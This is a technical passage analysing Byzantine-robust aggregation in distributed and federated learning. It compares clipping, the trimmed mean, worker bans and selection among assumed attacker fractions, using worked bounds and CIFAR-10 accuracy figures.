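Even that gap seems too large, because the printed term for the known case is too small. The proof takes the sum of √a over all rounds to be at most n√f/m, which is 200 in the example. But if the four attackers take turns, √a equals 1 in about 400 rounds, so the sum is 400. The corrected term is √f times the printed one, which reduces the gap to √n, or 10. The same step appears in the strongly convex case, which runs the convex method in stages. The non-convex bound is unaffected because it sums a rather than √a.

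The convex theorems still require some knowledge of f, the number of Byzantine workers, because in the unknown case their learning rate must stay below a cap proportional to mR₀/(σnf). An upper bound on f is enough, and the theorems already assume that f is at most a tenth of n − m. In the example, this bound allows up to nine Byzantine workers, and planning for nine instead of four multiplies the added term by 2.25. The learning rate for non-convex losses doesn't contain f.

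Heavy-tailed gradients, whose variance may be infinite, widen the gap. For these, Gorbunov and colleagues have each honest worker clip its gradient to a maximum length proportional to G·K^(1/p) before sending it, where K is the number of rounds and G bounds the p-th moment of the gradient's length for some p between 1 and 2. Workers can set this threshold without knowing the number of attackers, but the limit for the distance check now depends on G instead of σ. For convex losses, the Byzantine part of the bound grows as (n√δ/m)^(p/(p−1)) if the workers know a, and as (n²δ/m)^(p/(p−1)) if they don't. (The main text prints n²δ² in the second expression, but the proof gives n²δ.) By these expressions, the 20-fold gap in the example becomes 400-fold at p = 2 and 8,000-fold at p = 1.5.

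### What the omitted constants do to the gap

The table leaves out the constants 4043 and 42, which differ by a factor of 97. The error bound for the known case is therefore smaller only if attackers make up less than 1/97 of the active workers. With fewer than 97 active workers, even one attacker makes that bound the larger of the two.

With the constants restored, the proof for non-convex losses bounds the attackers' contribution to the average squared gradient length after K rounds by

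8 · 4043 · nfσ²/(Km(n − 2f − m)) if the workers know a, and by 8 · 42 · nfσ²/(Km) if they don't.

For 100 workers, four of them Byzantine, and one validator, the non-convex bound is about 142,000σ²/K when the number of Byzantine workers is known and 134,000σ²/K when it is unknown. The bound for the unknown case is slightly better, although the table shows it as 100 times worse. For convex losses, the printed learning rates give about 97,000σR₀/ε rounds with the count and 44,000σR₀/ε without it. The gap in the table appears only in much larger systems. With 10,000 workers, 400 of them Byzantine, the non-convex bound is about 95 times larger without the count.

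The count can still be useful to a group of 100, because the constant of 4043 reflects a loose proof more than the behaviour of clipping. The simple two-term derivation gives a squared error of at most 4δρ², which is 0.08σ² for one attacker among 100 workers. Under the plain average with its distance check, the same attacker can cause an error of about 14σ². A well-chosen threshold would probably help a great deal in the rounds under attack, although the theorems don't establish this for a group of that size.

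### Why attackers stop mattering at high accuracy

In every row of the table, the Byzantine term grows more slowly than the σ² noise term as ε shrinks. For non-convex losses, the noise term grows as 1/ε⁴ and the Byzantine term as 1/ε², whether or not the number of adversaries is known. At a small enough ε, training under attack therefore takes about as many rounds as training without attackers.

Reaching high accuracy requires a small learning rate. Each attack moves the parameters by the learning rate times a bounded shift, and the bans fix the expected number of attacks, so a smaller learning rate reduces the total damage.

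Without constants, the Byzantine term drops below the noise term once ε² is less than LΔ₀m/(n²δ) in the known case and LΔ₀m/(n³δ) in the unknown case. (The paper's second condition has an extra σ², which should cancel because it appears in both terms.) In the example, these values are LΔ₀/400 and LΔ₀/40,000. With the constants restored, the crossover is near ε² = LΔ₀/200,000 in both cases, and if σ² is as large as LΔ₀, the bounds reach it only after tens of billions of rounds. These are worst-case bounds, so actual runs may reach it far sooner, but the theorems guarantee that training under attack matches attack-free training only for runs much longer than anyone would plan.

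The parity comes from the bans. Karimireddy and colleagues use clipping and momentum without bans, and their bound on the average squared gradient length over T rounds has two noise terms, σ/√(nT) and σ√δ/√T (omitting the problem's other constants). Adding workers reduces only the first term, and the paper describes the second as impossible to improve. Reducing the second term to ε² takes δσ²/ε⁴ rounds. With four Byzantine workers in 100, this is four times the σ²/(nε⁴) rounds that noise requires without an attack, whatever the value of ε, because the attackers can continue throughout training.

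When the number of attackers is known, clipping limits how much an attacker can do in one round, and bans limit the number of rounds. When it is unknown, the distance check limits the damage per round instead of clipping. A project that copies this protocol's threshold but not its validators cannot claim its guarantee. The theorems also don't cover the fixed thresholds of 1 and 10 that Gorbunov and colleagues used in their experiments, because the proofs either compute τ from the exact a or set it to infinity.

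The bans also limit the protocol to settings where validators can recompute any gradient, which rules out hospitals or phones that keep their data private. The analysis assumes a fixed set of Byzantine workers. A machine with a temporary fault is banned permanently, and a banned attacker must not be able to rejoin under a new identity. Gorbunov and colleagues offer only a heuristic to prevent this, which requires newcomers to compute honest gradients for many rounds before their contributions count.

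### Whether the gap is necessary

Gorbunov and colleagues prove no lower bound for workers who don't know a. Their table shows the gap for only one design, and a different design might do better with the same information.

A large but finite threshold is an obvious compromise, since choosing one does not require knowing a. Suppose 100 workers clip at 20σ around a point close to the true gradient. One attacker can then shift the average by at most about 0.2σ, for a squared error of 0.04σ² instead of 14σ². Clipping displaces honest messages by at most σ²/(4 × 20σ) = 0.0125σ on average, or about 0.00016σ² when squared. This small error persists in quiet rounds, so a run aiming for ever higher accuracy would have to keep raising the threshold. The published theorems do not cover this compromise, but the calculation suggests that much of the loss comes from giving up clipping altogether.

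*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with an overlapping author, does not close the gap. It extends the approach to a class of problems that includes training two networks against each other. The method uses a server and keeps the plain average. The server accepts an average if it lies within a constant times σ of most workers' own gradients, and otherwise all workers draw new gradients. Random checks continue, but a mismatch now removes both the checker and the worker under check, so the others don't have to settle the dispute. For the version that restarts in stages, the Byzantine term is nfσ/(m√(με)). Since n²δ equals nf, this is the same as the strongly convex term for an unknown a. The paper also leaves open whether any method for these problems can reach arbitrary accuracy without either such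 checks or very large batches.

Without bans, not knowing the number of Byzantine workers need not weaken the guarantee much. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) study workers who may switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour, so permanent bans would make little sense. They observe that attackers can hide within the noise in honest workers' gradients and still bias every round by an amount of order σ√δ. Larger batches would reduce both the noise and the bias, but each worker would have to compute on the order of T² gradients over T rounds.

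The method gets most of the benefit of large batches while using only a few of them. In each round the workers draw a random number J, which equals j with probability 1/2^j, and compute gradients on batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples. The server aggregates each batch size robustly, then adds 2^J times the difference between the two larger batches' results to the single-example result. On average the differences cancel so that the bias is only that of a batch of about T examples, while the expected number of examples each worker processes per round grows only with log T.

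Dorfman and colleagues add an adaptive learning rate, which removes the need to know the Byzantine fraction. Their method nearly matches the best known rate for a fixed set of attackers, provided that the set changes in no more than about √T rounds. But they assume a hard limit on the noise of every honest gradient, while Karimireddy and colleagues need only a bounded variance. The rate they nearly match is also for methods that don't ban attackers, so attackers still add a term of order δσ²/ε⁴ that never becomes negligible.

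## Planning for an assumed maximum: the cost of guessing too low or too high

Most systems can neither count attackers nor ban them, so whoever sets up the aggregation rule has to assume a maximum, f̂, which may be lower than the true number, f. With the trimmed mean, guessing one too low can ruin a training run, while guessing one too high usually lowers accuracy by a few points. Clipping is less sensitive to low guesses. If the server knows the spread of honest messages and starts from a good reference point, setting f̂ to a quarter of f raises the error bound by only 25%.

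### Rules with the assumed maximum built in

The trimmed mean handles each coordinate separately. The server sorts the n values, drops the f̂ largest and the f̂ smallest, and averages the other n − 2f̂. With f̂ = 0, this is the plain average. With 16 workers and f̂ = 7, only the two middle values remain, and their average is the median.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced the usual way to state what such a rule guarantees in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

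‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. The left side is the aggregation error if S is the honest set, and the right side is κ times the variance of that set. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which workers are honest. The smallest κ that works is the rule's robustness coefficient.

Some earlier definitions used an upper bound on the Byzantine fraction. *Fixing by Mixing* uses the actual number f, so one can ask how a rule built for f̂ attackers performs when f differs from f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) answers this for guesses both below and above f.

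### Guessing too low

Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂, some rule is robust to f̂ Byzantine workers but has no finite κ for any larger number. Their example is the trimmed mean. Suppose f > f̂, the n − f honest workers all send 0, and the f Byzantine workers all send z > 0. Trimming removes f̂ of the Byzantine values and leaves f − f̂, so the output is z(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂). This violates the definition for every finite κ, because the honest variance is zero and the output must therefore be exactly 0.

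With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, and f̂ = 3, the output is z/10, and the attackers can make z as large as they like. The one Byzantine value that remains after trimming has a weight of 1/10, compared with 1/16 in a plain average, because trimming also removed honest values.

The same attack can make training diverge even on a very easy problem. Chen and colleagues give every honest worker the loss w²/2, where w is the model's only parameter, so the honest workers' gradients are identical and have no noise. The Byzantine workers send larger values each round. After round t, the parameter is at least t(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂), or t/10 in the example, for any starting point and any constant learning rate.

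The theorem shows only that some rules fail this way. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't use f̂, and they stay robust as long as attackers are a minority. Rules that trim still need a high enough guess. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) requires a trimming level at least as large as the Byzantine fraction for its guarantees, and lists adapting to an unknown fraction as an open problem.

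### Guessing too high

A rule that is robust to f̂ Byzantine workers is also robust to any smaller number f, with the same κ. Given an honest set of n − f vectors, the guarantee holds for each subset of size n − f̂. Averaging over these subsets gives the guarantee for the whole set, because on average the subsets have no more variance than the whole.

However, a rule built for f̂ cannot do as well as one built for f. Chen and colleagues prove that its coefficient against f Byzantine workers is at least

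κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

Zeros and ones are again enough to prove a lower bound on the error of a rule that assumes f̂ Byzantine workers when there are actually f. Let n − f̂ workers send 0 and f̂ workers send 1. The ones could all be Byzantine, in which case the honest workers agree on 0, so a rule that is robust to f̂ Byzantine workers must return 0. Now suppose that only f workers are Byzantine and that all of them sent 0. The honest messages are then f̂ ones and n − f − f̂ zeros, with mean f̂/(n − f) and variance f̂(n − f − f̂)/(n − f)². The output of 0 has a squared error of f̂²/(n − f)², which is f̂/(n − f − f̂) times the variance. When f̂ = f, this ratio equals the earlier floor of f/(n − 2f).

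For 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, the floor is 0.5 if the guess is correct (f̂ = 4) and 1.4 if f̂ = 7. At 1.4, even the best rule can do worse than one honest worker picked at random. If no workers are Byzantine and f̂ = 7, the floor is 7/9, or about 0.78, and the error comes entirely from ignoring seven honest workers whose data differ from the majority's.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had already proved, in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues draw from that work, the trimmed mean's coefficient without attackers is f̂/(n − f̂), which equals the floor. The coordinate-wise median has the same coefficient as a trimmed mean with the largest possible f̂, which is 0.78 for 16 workers, and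 the geometric median's coefficient is 1. A user who picks a median to avoid guessing f̂ therefore gets about the same coefficient as someone who always guesses the maximum.

When some workers are Byzantine, the best known rules may have coefficients well above the floor. Chen and colleagues construct a rule with a coefficient at most 84 times the floor for every f ≤ f̂. The server replaces each message with the average of its n − f̂ nearest neighbours, including itself, and then applies Krum to these averages. Krum alone has a coefficient of at most 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂). If a rule has coefficient κ, averaging neighbours first gives a coefficient of at most 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f). Combining the two bounds gives the factor of 84.

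This construction establishes how the best coefficient scales, but it isn't the obvious choice for a small system. With 16 workers and f = f̂ = 4, its bound is 40, compared with 9 for Krum alone and 4.5 for the trimmed mean. When the guess is exact, its bound is better than the trimmed mean's only if more than about 48% of the workers are Byzantine. Bareilles and colleagues study MultiKrum, which averages the m messages with the best Krum scores. For the same 16 workers and m = n − f, they prove that its coefficient is between 2 and 5.8.

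### The same floor in training

An error in one aggregation might average out over many rounds, but the error from a high guess can persist. Chen and colleagues analyse federated training, in which each worker takes several gradient steps on its own data and sends the resulting change in the parameters. For any rule that is robust to f̂, they construct a problem in which the average squared gradient length does not settle below

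f̂G²/(n − f − f̂),

where G² is the heterogeneity. The only exceptions are runs in which the parameters never move.

The construction reuses the zeros-and-ones example, with one parameter. The losses of f̂ honest workers are lowest at −1, and those of all other workers, including the Byzantine ones, are lowest at 0. The Byzantine workers follow the protocol throughout. In every round, n − f̂ workers send identical messages and the rule has to follow them, so with a suitable learning rate training settles at 0. The average honest loss is lowest at −f̂/(n − f), which is −7/12 when n = 16, f = 4 and f̂ = 7.

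The paper also proves that the average squared gradient length eventually falls to 90κG² or less. For the rule with the factor of 84, this upper bound is 7,560 times the floor. The two bounds depend on f̂ and G² in the same way, but they give little information about the size of the error in a given system.

Overestimating can do more harm when disagreement between workers also grows with the gradient, at a rate measured by the constant B². Ruan and colleagues prove that the unavoidable error is then of order κG²/(1 − κB²). With B² = 0.5, 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, and a rule that reaches the floor on κ, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 increases κ from 0.5 to 1.4. The expression then grows by a factor of seven, from 0.67G² to 4.7G². If B² is above 0.71, the expression is no longer finite at κ = 1.4, but it can still be finite at κ = 0.5.

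### Accuracy with sixteen workers

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided 50,000 training images equally among 16 workers and trained an image classifier with every f̂ from 0 to 7. The parameter α controls how evenly the classes are spread across workers. At α = 0.1 each worker has images mostly from a few classes, and at α = 10 the workers have similar mixes. They ran the tests with no Byzantine workers and with four that sent random noise. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

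| f̂ | α = 0.1, f = 0 | α = 0.1, f = 4 | α = 1, f = 0 | α = 1, f = 4 | α = 10, f = 0 | α = 10, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 78.76 | 10.11 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 12.85 | 77.31 | 10.04 | 79.45 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 9.17 | 77.13 | 10.00 | 79.63 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 11.46 | 76.76 | 23.98 | 78.28 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 54.58 | 76.80 | 74.19 | 77.93 | 75.80 |
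| 5 | 47.25 | 49.83 | 76.93 | 73.53 | 77.67 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 45.27 | 47.65 | 75.32 | 72.62 | 77.91 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 43.69 | 75.01 | 72.45 | 77.87 | 74.02 |

With four Byzantine workers, guesses of 0, 1 and 2 left accuracy near 10%, about chance level. Guessing 3 reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 points compared with the correct guess, while guessing 5 reduced it by at most 5 points.

The attack was a weak test of guessing too low. Random noise is positive about half the time, so the four Byzantine values in a coordinate usually fall on both sides of the honest ones. If all four are larger in magnitude than the honest values, trimming three from each end removes them unless they have the same sign, which happens in one coordinate out of eight. The Byzantine values left in those coordinates were enough to keep accuracy below 26%. If the attackers had agreed on a sign, one Byzantine value would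 have remained in every coordinate.

High guesses lowered accuracy most when workers had very different data. Without attackers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.61% to 43.38% at α = 0.1, but only from 80.24% to 77.87% at α = 10. This fits a floor proportional to G². The formula is a poorer guide to which increases in f̂ reduce accuracy most. At α = 0.1, the first two steps in f̂ account for 12.6 of the 22.2 points lost, although they raise the floor on κ only from 0 to 0.14, and it eventually reaches 0.78.

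At α = 0.1 and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers (54.58%) than with none (48.47%), even though the floor is also higher with four attackers. This is probably because the noise took up half of the eight trimmed places, so the server averaged eight of the 12 honest values in each coordinate instead of eight of 16. The floor describes a worst case in which Byzantine workers imitate the honest majority, whereas these attackers sent noise.

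These figures give a rough decision rule. Suppose a run will have either no attackers or four noisy ones, and only accuracy matters. At α = 0.1, choosing f̂ = 4 instead of 0 lowers accuracy by 17 points in the first case and raises it by 45 in the second, so f̂ = 4 is the better choice if the chance of an attack is above about 28%. At α = 10, it lowers accuracy by 2.3 points or raises it by 66, and the threshold falls to about 3%.

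Karimireddy, He and Jaggi recommend that practitioners who expect few Byzantine workers assume a small fraction, such as 0.05 to 0.1, which *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* says has almost no effect on convergence. They also suggest choosing the fraction by deciding how difficult an attack should be, since the attacker has to control that fraction of the workers, and they ask developers to state it openly. In the experiment above, f̂ = 1 is about 6% of the workers. This setting lowered performance by 0.8 points at α = 10 and 3.3 at α = 0.1, so "almost no effect" depends on workers having similar data.

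The opposite policy is to always assume that nearly half of the workers are Byzantine. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that its rule, which ignores messages farther than τ from the current estimate, stays robust under this assumption. But robustness here means only that κ is finite. In a large system where a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, assuming nearly half raises the lower bound on κ from 0.5 to about 2. With no Byzantine workers, it raises the bound from 0 to about 1.

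### Whether clipping fails in the same way

In clipping, f̂ enters only through the threshold. A server that assumes a fraction δ̂ = f̂/n sets τ = ρ/√δ̂, the threshold that would balance harm to honest messages against the attackers' influence if δ̂ were correct. Putting it into the two-term bound ρ²/τ + δτ gives

√δ·ρ · (√(δ̂/δ) + √(δ/δ̂)).

With the correct fraction, the bound on the unsquared error is 2√δ·ρ. A guess that is wrong by a factor of k in either direction multiplies this bound by (√k + 1/√k)/2, which is 1.06 for k = 2, 1.25 for k = 4 and 1.74 for k = 10. The bound on the squared error grows by the square of these factors, so a fourfold mistake raises it by 56%.

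The symmetry between low and high guesses comes partly from the loose term ρ²/τ, which can be tightened to ρ²/(4τ). The next table compares the two bounds in units of √δ·ρ.

| Assumed fraction δ̂ | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| δ/16 | 4.25 | 4.06 |
| δ/4 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| δ | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4δ | 2.5 | 1 |
| 16δ | 4.25 | 1.25 |

Under the tighter bound, the best δ̂ in τ = ρ/√δ̂ is four times the true fraction of attackers, and a sixteenfold overestimate is no worse than the exact value. This favors guessing high when the fraction is uncertain. Another reason to guess high is that attackers can always cause their full share of the error in the bound by sending long messages in one direction, whereas the error from clipping honest messages reaches its maximum only for particular distributions.

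Clipping does not fail abruptly when the guess f̂ is too low, as the trimmed mean does. With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, the attackers can shift a clipped average by at most δτ = ρ/√f̂. This is 0.5ρ for f̂ = 4, 0.58ρ for f̂ = 3 and ρ for f̂ = 1. The threshold becomes infinite and the protection disappears only at f̂ = 0. In the training problem with loss w²/2, if workers send gradients and the server clips them about zero at a fixed τ, the four attackers can hold the parameter at τ/3 when the learning rate is small, but they cannot make it diverge.

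Guessing too high also has a different effect when the clipping threshold is fixed, because the floor of f̂/(n − f − f̂) doesn't apply. Suppose nine honest workers send 0, seven honest workers send 1, and the server assumes f̂ = 7. Any rule that is robust to seven Byzantine workers has to return 0. The expected squared distance between two workers' values is 0.525, so the clipping threshold is √0.525/√(7/16), or about 1.1. With any reference point between 0 and 1, the server clips nothing and returns the exact average, 0.4375.

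But if the seven workers were Byzantine, the server would still return 0.4375, even though the nine honest workers agree on 0. The trimmed mean would return 0. The error from clipping at a fixed threshold depends on the assumed spread ρ, which may be much larger than the actual disagreement among honest workers. Fixed-threshold clipping is therefore not (f, κ)-robust for any κ.

The harm from a wrong δ̂ also stays mild only if the server knows ρ well. Since τ = ρ/√δ̂, a fourfold error in ρ changes the threshold as much as a sixteenfold error in δ̂. If the server overestimates ρ fourfold and underestimates δ fourfold, the errors compound, making τ eight times too large and the simple bound about four times its best value.

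### Clipping from a poor starting point

The calculation above assumes that the honest messages' mean squared distance from the reference point is at most ρ². If the reference point is much farther away, the server needs a larger threshold and several steps, and assuming too few adversaries can then stop the estimate from improving.

The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues shows where this happens. It sets the threshold from δ, ρ and a bound B on the current error, and then bounds the error after the next step. Suppose the server knows a valid B but uses δ̂ in place of δ. With the threshold that minimizes the proof's bound when δ̂ is correct, the next step multiplies B² by

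3.08 · [(1 − δ)² · δ̂/(1 − δ̂) + δ² · (1 − δ̂)/δ̂] + 8δ²

and adds a multiple of ρ². For a small δ̂, the second term in the brackets dominates, and the factor is about 3.08δ²/δ̂. The bound therefore stops shrinking when δ̂ falls to about 3δ², or about 8δ² with the larger threshold printed in the paper.

When 10% of the workers are Byzantine, the factor is 0.63 for the correct guess, 0.80 for δ̂ = 0.05 and 1.64 for δ̂ = 0.02. The bound stops shrinking when the factor passes 1, near δ̂ = 0.036, which is more than a third of the true fraction. When only 1% are Byzantine, this happens near δ̂ = 0.0003, about 1/32 of the true fraction. Systems with few attackers therefore tolerate larger relative errors. The bound also stops shrinking when the guess is far too high, at about δ̂ = 0.25 in both cases.

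A failure of the bound need not be a failure of the method, but a simple attack shows that this one is real up to a constant. Wang and colleagues prove that centered clipping is (f, κ)-robust for any Byzantine minority if the server sets τ² to (1 − δ)/δ times the honest messages' mean squared distance from the current estimate. No server knows that distance exactly, but suppose this one does and has only δ wrong. Let all honest workers send the same vector, and let the estimate be a distance D away from it. The threshold is then D√((1 − δ̂)/δ̂), which is longer than D for any δ̂ below one half, so no honest message is clipped. The honest workers pull the estimate back by (1 − δ)D, the Byzantine workers push it away by δτ, and the new distance is

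δ · (1 + √((1 − δ̂)/δ̂)) · D.

The distance grows at every step if δ̂/(1 − δ̂) is smaller than the square of δ/(1 − δ). If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, this happens for any δ̂ below 0.012. With four Byzantine workers among 16, each step multiplies the distance by 0.68 for f̂ = 4, 0.77 for f̂ = 3, 0.91 for f̂ = 2 and 1.22 for f̂ = 1. Clipping therefore tolerates a larger underestimate here than the trimmed mean, which already fails at f̂ = 3, but clipping also fails at f̂ = 1.

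The distance keeps growing because the threshold grows with it, which lets the Byzantine workers push the estimate farther at each step. A fixed threshold prevents this. In the same example with 16 workers and a fixed τ, the estimate moves τ/2 towards the honest vector at each step while it is more than τ away, and eventually settles at a distance of τ/3.

A fixed threshold makes recovery slow. If the estimate starts 100ρ from the honest vector and the server sets τ = ρ/√δ̂ with the correct f̂ = 4, the threshold is 2ρ and the estimate takes about 100 steps to recover. With f̂ = 1, the threshold is 4ρ and recovery takes about 50 steps, but the estimate settles 1.33ρ from the honest vector instead of 0.67ρ.

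## Replacing the count with knowledge of the spread

A server that knows how widely honest messages scatter can do almost as well without knowing the number of Byzantine workers. If it knows neither the honest standard deviation σ nor the Byzantine fraction δ, no method can guarantee an error of order σ√δ. For clipping, one sensibly chosen threshold gives most of the benefit of knowing the count, but finding a trustworthy value for the spread is harder.

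### Why the server has to know something

A rule that returns the exact average whenever all n workers are honest must return the average of every list of n vectors, because any such list might have come from n honest workers. The rule is therefore the plain average, which a single Byzantine worker can move anywhere. Karimireddy and colleagues require an exact average when δ = 0, but centered clipping meets this requirement only because a server that knows δ = 0 sets an infinite threshold.

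Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) show in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* that the same problem arises even when only an approximate answer is required. In their example, restated in terms of workers, nine workers send 0 and one sends 21. The right answer is 2.1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the tenth is adversarial, and the server cannot determine which from the messages.

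An error of order σ√δ would have to be zero in both cases, because δ is zero if everyone is honest, and σ is zero if the tenth worker is lying, since the honest messages are then identical. Adding a fixed tolerance to the bound doesn't help. With a tolerance of 1, the output would have to be at most 1 in case the tenth worker is lying and at least 1.1 in case everyone is honest. Replacing 21 with 21ε gives the same contradiction for a larger tolerance ε.

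Knowing either σ or a bound on the fraction of Byzantine workers is enough to resolve the example. A server that knows σ can keep removing the message farthest from the mean until the mean squared deviation of the rest is of order σ². If σ is 1, it removes the 21 and returns 0. If σ is 6.3, the standard deviation of the ten messages, it removes nothing and returns 2.1. Even if the 21 is Byzantine in this second case, the error of 2.1 is close to σ√δ, which is 2.0. A server that knows only that at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine can trim one message from each end and return 0. If all ten workers are honest, its error is also 2.1, which is about σ√δ with δ equal to the tenth it allowed for.

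*Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) contains a parallel result about estimating a probability density from partly corrupted samples. A method can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption if the smoothness of the density is known, or to unknown smoothness if the amount of corruption is known, but it cannot adapt to both at once.

### Selecting among several assumed fractions

Jain and colleagues give a general procedure for a server that knows the spread. It uses an estimator that takes an assumed fraction β of adversaries and returns an answer x_β. If β is at least the true fraction δ, x_β lies within a distance r(β) of the right answer x; otherwise, x_β may be anything. The bound r(β) grows with β, and the server can compute it because it knows the spread.

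The server runs the estimator on the same messages at several values of β. Two answers agree if the distance between them is at most the sum of their bounds. The server keeps the answer for the smallest β whose answer agrees with those for all larger values.

The kept answer's distance from x is at most three times the best bound, r(β₀), where β₀ is the smallest value tried that is at least δ. At β₀ and above, every answer is within its own bound of x, so the answer at β₀ agrees with those at all larger values. The server therefore keeps the answer at some β* no larger than β₀. That answer agrees with the one at β₀, so the two are at most r(β*) + r(β₀) ≤ 2r(β₀) apart. The answer at β₀ is at most r(β₀) from x, so the kept answer is at most 3r(β₀) from x.

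Suppose, for example, that r(β) = √β and the server tries four levels. For single numbers, two answers agree if and only if their ranges in the last column overlap.

| Assumed fraction β | Bound √β | Answer | Range containing x if δ ≤ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.53 to 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.40 to 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.20 to 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.68 to 1.12 |

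The server rejects the answer 0.90 because it is consistent with the answer at 0.4 but not with those at 0.2 and 0.1. It keeps the answer 0.12, which is consistent with both answers above it.

A variant lowers the factor to 2. The server draws a ball of radius r(β) around each answer, finds the smallest β for which the balls at β and all larger values have a point in common, and returns any such point. That point and x both lie in the ball for β₀, so they are at most 2r(β₀) apart.

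No procedure that uses only the answers and their bounds can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose there are two levels, with bounds ε and 1 and answers 1 + ε and 0. The right answer could be 1, with both bounds valid, or −1, with only the larger one valid. To achieve a factor c in both cases, the output must be within cε of 1 and within c of −1. These points are 2 apart, so c is at least 2/(1 + ε), which approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

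To choose the levels, Jain and colleagues start from the highest fraction the estimator can withstand and divide repeatedly by a number θ until the bound falls below a tolerance ε. This takes at most ⌈log_θ(1/r⁻¹(ε))⌉ runs. For r(β) = √β and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 7 runs with θ = 2 and 49 with θ = 1.1. The coarser grid can raise the error by a further factor of √2, because δ may fall just above a level. A small system needs no grid, because the number of Byzantine workers is a whole number with few possible values. With 16 workers, a Byzantine minority can only have between one and seven members.

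The idea predates this formulation. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applies it to an unknown corruption level, also with a factor of 3. The paper traces the idea to Lepski's method, a statistical technique from the 1990s for choosing a tuning parameter.

The procedure does not estimate the number of attackers. In the example, the rejection of 0.90 shows that more than 5% of the workers are Byzantine, provided the bounds hold. Keeping 0.12 does not show that at most 10% are Byzantine, because if 20% are, they may have arranged the agreement. The guarantee is then 3 × 0.45 ≈ 1.34 instead of 0.95. The server has a good answer in either case, but it cannot determine which guarantee applies.

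Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, prove that this gap is unavoidable for Gaussian data with known covariance. From n samples in d dimensions, a method can estimate the mean with error of order √(d/n) + δ without knowing δ. But a region that is computed without δ and reliably contains the mean must have a diameter of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/δ). In one dimension with a million clean samples, ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 0.001 and the region is about 0.27 wide. Halving that width requires raising the number of samples to the fourth power. The region has to be wide even when the data are clean, because contaminated data from a Gaussian with a different mean could look the same.

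### What selection adds to centered clipping

To apply the procedure to clipping, the server computes one output for each β, using the threshold τ = ρ/√β and the same reference point each time. If the honest messages' mean squared distance from that point is at most ρ², the two-term derivation gives r(β) = 2√β·ρ. This value also covers the error from the honest share that Byzantine vectors displace, because with the tighter bound on the clipping error, the three errors add up to at most (1/4 + 1 + √β)·√β·ρ, which is below 2√β·ρ for any Byzantine minority.

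For clipping, however, the factor of 3 is often worse than the penalty for guessing the Byzantine fraction. If a fixed threshold is based on a fraction that is wrong by a factor of k, the bound is (√k + 1/√k)/2 times the best one, which reaches 3 when k is about 34. With 100 workers, a server that always assumes 7% are Byzantine is off by a factor of at most about seven for any Byzantine count from 1 to 50, so its bound is at most 1.52 times the best. By the same calculation, selection has the better guarantee only with more than about 2,300 workers, or 390 for the variant with the factor of 2.

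Selection can also keep a bad threshold. Suppose ten of 100 workers are Byzantine, honest messages scatter symmetrically around the reference point, and the server tries every count from 1 to 49. The attackers all send very long vectors in one direction. At the threshold for one Byzantine worker, 10ρ, they shift the output by ρ. At the correct threshold, 3.2ρ, they shift it by 0.32ρ. The two outputs are 0.68ρ apart, which is within the 0.83ρ their bounds allow, so they agree. The output at 10ρ also agrees with the outputs at all the other thresholds, so the server keeps it. A fixed threshold set for 7% Byzantine workers would have limited the shift to 0.38ρ.

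The procedure is more useful when nobody attacks. The server can include β = 0, which makes the output the plain average and the bound zero. If all workers are honest and the other bounds hold, the procedure returns the exact average, whereas a fixed threshold for 7% would have an error of at most 0.07ρ. Returning the exact average is consistent with the argument about the plain average because the known spread rules out some lists of messages.

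Selection also helps rules that fail abruptly when the guess is too low, such as the trimmed mean. With four Byzantine workers out of 16 and an honest variance known to be at most σ², the trimmed mean's error is at most √4.5·σ, or about 2.1σ, if the guess is correct. With selection, the error is at most 6.4σ, and the number of Byzantine workers need not be known. The floor of f̂/(n − f − f̂) that Chen and colleagues proved for high guesses does not apply to the selected answer, because that answer's bound is based on the known spread rather than the honest messages' actual variance.

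All of this assumes that the bounds hold in the current round, but the theorem for centered clipping bounds only the expected squared error. By Markov's inequality, the squared error exceeds 140 times its expected value with probability at most 1/140, so the server has to multiply each squared bound by 140 for all seven levels to hold together in 95% of rounds. This makes the distances about 12 times larger and raises the factor of 3 to about 35. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* avoids this increase because its bounds hold with high probability and depend on the number of levels only logarithmically.

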